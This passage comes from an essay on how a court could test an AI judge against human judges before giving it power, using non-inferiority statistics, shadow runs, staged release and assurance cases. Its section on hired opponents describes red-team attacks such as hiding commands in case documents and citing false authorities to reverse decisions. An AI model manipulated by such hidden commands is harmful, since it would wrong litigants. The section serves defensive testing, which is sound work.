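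Officials don't necessarily trust a machine more than a person. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found they were no more likely to follow the algorithm. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits, which may have made them wary. The result also doesn't show whether they relied too much on both kinds of advice. A judge who treats an AI draft like one from a trusted clerk could still miss its mistakes.

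Better AI may make the reviewer's job harder. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading a draft judgment is a different task, but a judge who has signed 200 sound drafts in a row may similarly stop expecting mistakes.

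Judges also have limited time to check a draft. Those in the Pakistani trial reported spending about 16 hours a week on research and writing and deciding 115 cases a month, which leaves roughly 37 minutes of research and writing per case. That may be enough to correct a draft's language, but it isn't enough to reread the evidence in a long case file and reach an independent view.

A judge's value as a safeguard depends on which drafts she changes, and changing many doesn't necessarily make her a better one. Most bail judges who overrode a risk score, for example, made worse predictions than the score. In the invented example below, reviewers work with two systems, and system B's mistakes are easier to spot.

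| Per 1,000 cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 80 | 200 |
| Wrong drafts the reviewer corrects | 40 | 160 |
| Right drafts the reviewer spoils | 18 | 16 |
| Wrong final decisions | 58 | 56 |

The court using system B does slightly better in its final decisions. But without reviewers, system A would make 80 errors and system B would make 200. Results from assisted judges can therefore make a poor system look ready to work alone, or make a good one look bad if reviewers often reject sound drafts.

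Courts could avoid this problem by storing every draft as the system first wrote it, along with the judge's changes. Independent experts could then assess a sample of both versions without knowing which was which. The sample would need to include drafts the judge didn't change, because those could contain mistakes the judge missed.

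## How a comparison before deployment could be designed

A court could test how well an automated judge decides alone by comparing it with human judges before giving it any power. The design below is an illustration with invented figures. The court in it decides 10,000 small contract claims like the freelancer's each year, using only documents. Each claim is worth up to £10,000, and the court's human judges get about 10% of them wrong.

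### Choosing the cases and the measures

The court first has to write down which claims the system would decide. This court includes disputes about payment for services and excludes any claim that involves alleged fraud or depends on whether a witness is honest. A clerk must be able to apply the rule on the day a claim arrives. Otherwise someone could drop the hard claims after seeing which ones the system got wrong.

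The main measure is whether the right side wins, meaning whether the claimant is owed anything once the court has dealt with any counterclaim. The court has to pick one main measure in advance, because a supplier who can choose among ten afterwards will probably find one on which the system looks good. The court also records four other things:

- how far each award is from the right amount, and in which direction, to reveal any bias
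- whether the reasons are sound and every cited authority exists
- whether errors fall more heavily on some groups, such as people without a lawyer
- grave errors, which here means any that cost someone more than £5,000

The reference standard is the majority decision of three experienced judges from other courts, who decide each file from scratch. Hasday's alternative is to use a higher court's decisions as the standard. That would work only if the higher court reviewed a random sample of cases, because few people appeal small claims.

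The system must also stay the same throughout the test. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) includes a checklist for reporting on AI systems that grade other medical AI, and most of it applies to courts. It covers the model version, the full instructions, how staff prepare the input, the settings, the tools, and the rules on excluded cases and invalid outputs. In this court's test, a file counts as an error if the system produces no decision on it. If the supplier changes anything on the checklist, the test starts again.

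### How much worse still counts as "at least as well"

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result may only mean that the sample was too small. For example, if judges and the system decide 100 claims each, and the judges get 10 wrong and the system 15, the difference is not statistically significant. Yet the result is compatible with the system being 14 percentage points worse, so it would not support a supplier's claim that the system performs as well as judges.

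Medical researchers test claims like this with a better method, the non-inferiority trial. They fix a margin M before the trial and start from the assumption that the new treatment is worse than the old one by at least M. They reject that assumption only if the data would be very unlikely under it. To check this, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for how much worse the new treatment is, and the treatment passes if the whole interval is below M. A treatment that is exactly M worse then has a 2.5% chance of passing.

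The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, shows how to derive a margin from evidence. Earlier trials of streptokinase, a drug for heart attacks, suggested it lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with a placebo, and by at least 2.1 points after allowing for chance. Regulators decided a new drug, reteplase, should keep at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so its trial had to rule out an increase of 1.05 points in the death rate compared with streptokinase. The trial did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

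A court can't copy this calculation, because nothing in law corresponds to a placebo. The nearest thing might be a rule that the claimant always wins. If that rule would be wrong in 40% of claims and judges are wrong in 10%, the judges' "benefit" is 30 percentage points. A system that kept half of that benefit could be wrong in 25% of claims, which no court should accept. Even in medicine, according to the FDA guidance, passing the test shows that a drug works, but only rarely that it is equivalent to the older one.

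The court therefore has to decide directly how many extra errors it would tolerate. That choice is open to dispute even in medicine. In comments on a 2010 draft of the guidance, EFSPI, a European federation of drug-industry statisticians, called the decision about how much benefit to preserve "subjective". Margins vary in practice. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial of antibiotics for children with pneumonia that used a margin of eight points. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which compares the accuracy of AI decision models, uses two points and recommends a smaller margin where wrong actions have serious consequences.

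This court chooses a margin of two points. With 10,000 claims a year, it accepts a small risk of approving a system that makes 200 extra errors. An eight-point margin would raise the figure to 800 and could nearly double the number of people who wrongly lose. The FDA guidance allows a larger margin for a drug with some other important advantage, and a court could make the same argument for a system that decides in a week instead of a year. But people who wrongly lose gain little from a faster decision, so their representatives should have a say in the margin and the supplier should not.

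### Deciding the same files

In a shadow run, the system decides every new claim in parallel with the court for six months. Its decisions are stored where no judge or party can see them, and only the human judge's decision counts. Because the files are new, they can't have been in the system's training data, and their ordinary form gives it no sign that it is being tested. The judges are doing their ordinary work, so the court doesn't have to pay them to decide invented cases or worry that they will take less care over them.

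Ben-Michael and colleagues took a similar approach when they assessed the risk score in the Dane County bail trial. Contract claims are easier to study this way than bail decisions, because a panel can assess either result from the same file.

The panel doesn't have to decide all 5,000 claims that arrive in the six months. If the judge and the system both find for the freelancer, they are either both right or both wrong, so the claim can't affect the difference between their error rates. Suppose they disagree about who wins in 12% of claims. The panel decides those 600, any others in which the two awards differ by more than £5,000, and a random 600 of the claims on which they agree. The random sample is used to estimate how often the judge and the system make the same mistake, and it stops panel members from assuming that every file is disputed. At one hour per file for each of three members,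 1,200 files would take 3,600 hours, or about two years of one person's work, compared with 15,000 hours for all 5,000.

Panel members decide who should win, and how much they should receive, before reading any judgment, so good writing can't affect the main measure. They then compare the two sets of reasons instead of scoring each against a list, because comparison worked better in the study by Yang and colleagues.

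A clerk disguises the style by putting both judgments into the same template, with fixed headings for the facts, issues, law and result. The clerk may cut greetings and repetition but must not repair an argument. In *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German law, three graders marked each of 45 answers without knowing whether it was written by people, by models, or by both together. The court should also ask its panel to guess which judgment came from the machine. If the panel guesses correctly in 80% of pairs, the disguise has failed and the court should give little weight to the scores for reasons, though the scores for outcomes would remain valid.

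Having other AI models do the scoring would be cheaper, but models share errors. For this reason, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), which used four AI graders from different companies, also had three people mark a blind sample of 50 answers. A court has even more reason to use people, since an AI grader that misread a rule in the same way as the automated judge would mark the misreading as correct.

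### How many claims the test needs

Assume first that the panel is always right, and that the judges and the system decide different claims. Let p and q be their error rates. The number of claims needed on each side is

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / M²

The 1.96 keeps the chance of passing a system that is exactly M worse at 2.5%. The 1.28 gives a system that is exactly as good as the judges a 90% chance of passing, which statisticians call the power of the test. The squared sum is about 10.51. With both error rates at 10% and a two-point margin,

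n = 10.51 × (0.09 + 0.09) / 0.02² ≈ 4,730

so the court would need 9,460 claims in total. If the judges and the system decide the same claims, difficult files affect both sides equally, and only their disagreements add uncertainty. Let d be the share of claims in which exactly one of them is right. Then

n = 10.51 × d / M² = 10.51 × 0.12 / 0.02² ≈ 3,150

In this example, the judge and the system are both wrong in 4% of claims, only the judge is wrong in 6%, and only the system is wrong in 6%.

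Real panels make mistakes, and these tend to hide differences. Suppose the panel is wrong in 10% of claims, independently of the judges' and the system's own errors. A decider who is really wrong 10% of the time will seem to be wrong in 18% of claims (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). A real difference of two points will look like 1.6 points, because each panel error swaps the apparent winner and the whole difference shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2 × 0.1. The court has to shrink the margin by the same factor. For separate claims,

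n = 10.51 × (2 × 0.18 × 0.82) / 0.016² ≈ 12,100

For shared claims, the panel's mistakes don't change how often the judge and the system disagree, so the disagreement rate d stays at 12% and only the margin shrinks.

| Claims decided by judges and system | Panel always right | Panel wrong in 10% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Different claims | 4,730 each (9,460 in all) | 12,100 each (24,200 in all) |
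| The same claims | 3,150 | 4,930 |

Six months of claims are therefore just enough. If the judge and the system disagree about 600 of the 5,000 claims, the system passes when the panel sides with it in at least 285 of them. Because the test allows a two-point margin, a system that is really one point worse than the judges would pass about 36% of the time. Halving the margin would require four times as many claims. With the two-point margin, a system that is really two points better than the judges would need only about a quarter of the 5,000 claims.

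The test by Calderon and colleagues needs only 50 to 100 items, mainly because it allows a much larger shortfall. *BenGER* used the test with allowed shortfalls of 15 and 20 points. For an allowed shortfall of 15 points, the formula for shared claims gives a sample size of 56 claims.

The panel's error rate affects the result of the comparison as well as its cost. The FDA guidance warns that careless work in an ordinary trial tends to hide a real benefit, whereas in a non-inferiority trial it can make an inferior drug pass. If a hurried panel were wrong in 30% of claims, a system that was really four points worse would appear only 1.6 points worse. A court that kept the two-point margin and tested enough claims would then probably approve the system. To check for a high error rate, the court could have a second panel decide 500 of the same files without seeing the first panel's answers. If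 each panel is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree in 82% of files. If they agree in only 58%, each is probably wrong about 30% of the time. Shared mistakes would make both panels look more accurate than they are, which is one reason to add files whose answers are known.

### Claims that raise the same legal issue

The calculations so far treat every claim as separate evidence. But if the system misreads the rule on late delivery, it may get 30 claims wrong for the same reason. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size by

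1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the average number of claims on each issue. The correlation r measures how similar the results are within an issue, from 0 (no more alike than any other claims) to 1 (identical). With 30 claims per issue and a correlation of only 0.02, the multiplier is 1.58, and the court needs about 7,800 claims covering 260 issues.

More claims on the same few issues can't make up for a lack of issues. If the court's caseload raises only 50 issues, even an unlimited number of claims will be worth no more than 50 / 0.02, or 2,500, independent ones. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) similarly warns that when software tests draw many tasks from a few projects, no statistical technique can fully compensate for the shortage of projects.

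The court can avoid the problem by accepting a less general result. It can list the issues that its small contract claims raise, test the system on all of them, and conclude only that the system performs well on those issues. It then doesn't need the multiplier, because it isn't trying to predict performance on untested issues. Any claim that raises a new issue goes to a human judge. If a new statute on late payment were passed, human judges would also decide the affected claims until the system had passed a test on them.

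Groups of litigants need samples of their own. If 10% of claimants have no lawyer and write in a second language, the test will include about 500 of them. Even if the system does exactly as well as the judges on those claims, the result will be uncertain by almost four points either way. The court could set a five-point margin for this group and keep collecting until it had 790 claims, which would take about nine and a half months. However, a system that equals the judges would have only a 90% chance of passing each such test, and a 59% chance of passing five of them if the results were independent. The court should therefore test only the few groups that matter most separately.

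### Grave errors and the example of driverless cars

A sample large enough to compare ordinary errors may be too small to measure rare ones. If a system makes no grave errors in n claims, its highest plausible rate of grave error is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three, and it holds because (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of no grave errors at an error rate of p, is 5% when p is about 3/n. After 3,000 claims without a grave error, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000, or ten grave errors a year in this court. To show a rate of no more than one a year, the court would need 30,000 claims without a grave error, which is three years' work.

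The judges' own record would be no clearer. If they make a grave error once in 2,000 claims, there is about a 22% chance that they will make none in 3,000. It is reasonable to require that a system make no more grave errors than judges do, but a test before deployment can't prove that it meets this requirement.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, similarly concluded that test drives alone couldn't prove driverless cars safe enough before release. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving. The fleet would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing that it was 20%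 safer than people. The report added that people's driving was also changing, since there had been 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

In a mailing-list message titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, the safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016) addressed part of this problem by proposing to count crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are far more common, and seat belts and airbags will prevent the same share of deaths whoever is driving. On his reading of RAND's graph, about a million miles would be enough. A court could similarly count smaller mistakes of the kind that lead to grave ones, such as misreading a date or overlooking a payment. But small mistakes may lead to grave ones differently when a machine makes them. For example, a human judge who misreads a figure may notice that the resulting award is absurd, whereas a model might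 not.

Driverless cars eventually built up a long record, mostly by carrying passengers. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, and calculates that it had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million of those miles and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would report to the police, although in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Analysts point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped beforehand, according to Quartz (2026). An AI judge's good record on small contract claims would likewise be limited to that kind of case.

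Automated judges are harder to evaluate than self-driving cars, partly because a wrong judgment is not visible the way a crash is. Even crashes are hard to count. IIHS had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes as not real or not relevant, and estimated that people would have reported only 22% of the rest. Litigants also have a reason to study an automated judge's software, whereas other road users do not normally study a car's software to make it crash. However, a court can reopen a wrong money judgment and order repayment, which makes a cautious release easier to justify for small claims than for cars, and much easier than for decisions to evict or imprison people.

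### Hired opponents and planted cases

A sample of ordinary claims tests the system only against ordinary litigants, so the court also has to hire people to act like dishonest or very determined ones. It gives a team of lawyers and security specialists 200 files that the system has correctly decided against one side, and pays them for each result they can reverse without adding a new fact or a genuine legal argument. The team may hide commands in documents, cite false authorities and try hundreds of phrasings.

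The success rate in such an exercise doesn't estimate how often real litigants would succeed, because it depends on the team's skill and time. The court should therefore record how many hours each success took. If one person can reverse a £7,000 claim in an afternoon, ordinary litigants will soon do the same, but few people will find it worth the trouble if it takes ten specialists a month. Even one hidden command that works should stop the project until the supplier fixes the weakness, because one person can share it with thousands. The court should also give some of the reworded submissions to human judges, since good advocacy sways them too and the system should only have to resist it as well as they do.

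Planted cases have known answers and can cover situations that are rare in the sample. The court could take a real claim and write a second version in which one decisive fact differs, such as whether a customer cancelled on the 14th day or the 15th, so that the result must change. If only the claimant's spelling differs, the result must stay the same. To test fact-finding, the court could pay people to carry out a small contract, argue about it by email and submit an incomplete file. The organisers would know facts such as the day a handbook arrived, but the panel and the system would have to work them out from the file.

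If the court lists 40 rules, it could plant 30 cases for each, or 1,200 in total. By the rule of three, 30 correct answers out of 30 show only that the error rate for a given legal rule is probably below 10%. But 30 cases are enough to expose a system that misreads a rule every time, an error that a random sample could easily miss. The court could also test the panel by mixing some of the planted cases into the panel's files.

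### Release in stages

Shadow running can't show how people will behave once the decisions are binding. Lawyers will start to tailor their arguments to the AI judge, more people may file claims, and some losers may refuse to accept the result. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for driverless cars for a similar reason, along with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in.

The first stage includes only claims in which both sides agree to use the system, up to 1,000 in total. The court randomly assigns half of these to the system and half to a judge, and compares how often the losing side objects and how long each claim takes. In the second stage, the system handles a fifth of all eligible claims, and in the third stage it handles most of them. Judges should still decide some eligible claims in the third stage so that the court keeps a human baseline and enough people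 who can do the work.

At every stage, a losing party can have a human judge rehear the claim from the beginning at no cost. The judge receives the original file without the automated decision. A free rehearing protects people only if they know about it and have time to use it, so the first paragraph of the decision should explain how to request one, and nobody should have to pay what the decision orders before the deadline for requesting a rehearing passes. Rehearings, like appeals, can't measure accuracy, so the court also has to check a random sample of decisions.

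The court should write the stopping rules before the first stage begins, before anyone has staked their reputation on the system. Suppose reviewers decide 100 random claims afresh each month, and assume for simplicity that they are always right. The court suspends the system if they find 18 or more errors in a month. If the true error rate were 10%, chance alone would trigger a suspension in about 1% of months, so the chance of at least one such false alarm in a year would be about 11%. If the error rate had doubled to 20%, the court would notice within one month 73% of the time and within two months 93% of the time. Checking the results weekly and stopping at the first bad one would cause many more false alarms, unless the court set a higher threshold.

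The court should not wait for statistical evidence if the system makes one grave error or a rehearing reveals that it has misread a rule. In either case, the court stops using the system for that type of claim and searches all earlier decisions for the same mistake. The Australian and Michigan benefit agencies had no such safeguard, and their errors lasted for years.

### Testing again after each change

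When the supplier offers a new version, the court runs the old and new versions on its 5,000 stored files. If the results differ for 150 files, the panel needs to decide only those it hasn't already decided. The hired opponents also repeat every attack that has worked. This might take a few weeks instead of six months.

Small losses can add up, however. If each new version is allowed to be up to one point worse than the last, five updates could make the system five points worse, even though each passed its test. Medical statisticians call this biocreep. The court should therefore compare every version with the first one it approved, and run a new comparison with human judges every two years or so. By then the stored files will be out of date, and the supplier may have tuned the system to them. The judges may also have improved, perhaps by using AI themselves.

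Performance can also change because the claims change, even if the system stays the same. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes an automatic check for this, which estimates the probability that each of a classifier's answers is correct, then tests whether the average on new data has fallen more than a set margin below the average on the test data. A court could use such a check as an early warning between monthly reviews. It would not detect mistakes that the system makes with full confidence, so it can't replace the reviewers.

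### Putting the evidence into one argument

An assurance case combines the court's statistical result, list of attacks, planted cases, and unsettled questions into a single written argument that the system is good enough for a stated use. Engineers use such arguments for equipment whose failure could kill people. Waymo, for example, uses its Safety Case to judge whether its cars are ready, and its crash record as a check afterward.

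The argument starts with one precise claim, for example that version 4.1 of the system, with a specified set of instructions, decides a particular court's small contract disputes from documents at least as well as the court's current judges. The people making the argument then divide this claim into smaller ones, and give the evidence for each and the strongest reason to doubt it.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
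|---|---|---|
| It picks the right winner nearly as often as judges, or more often | Comparison on 5,000 claims | The panel may share the judges' or the system's mistakes |
| It treats the chosen groups no worse than judges do | Extra samples, twin files | Smaller groups that nobody tested |
| Grave errors are rare | No grave errors in 5,000 claims | The rate could still be 1 in 1,700 |
| Litigants can't easily manipulate it | Hired opponents | New methods of attack |
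| The court will find and correct mistakes | Rehearings, monthly reviews, stopping rules | Losers may not ask, and reviewers may become careless |
| The approved version is the one in use | Locked settings, retests | The supplier may make a change without telling the court |

Setting out the argument as separate claims prevents a strong result on one from hiding a weak result on another. A system could easily win the comparison and still fail because one sentence of hidden text can reverse its decisions. Separating the claims also shows which safeguards depend on each other. Since no test can prove that grave errors are rare enough, the third claim is acceptable only if the fifth is true, and a court that stopped its monthly reviews would have to withdraw both.

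An assurance case can also become a defence of a decision already made. The people who write it often work for the organisation that wants the system, and a long document with evidence on every page looks convincing. The court should therefore pay an independent team to challenge the argument, publish the team's objections next to it, and leave the final approval to someone who doesn't benefit from the savings. The *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* study describes a non-inferiority result as a decision with a controlled risk of error, not as proof. The assurance case as a whole isn't proof either, so the approval should have an expiry date.
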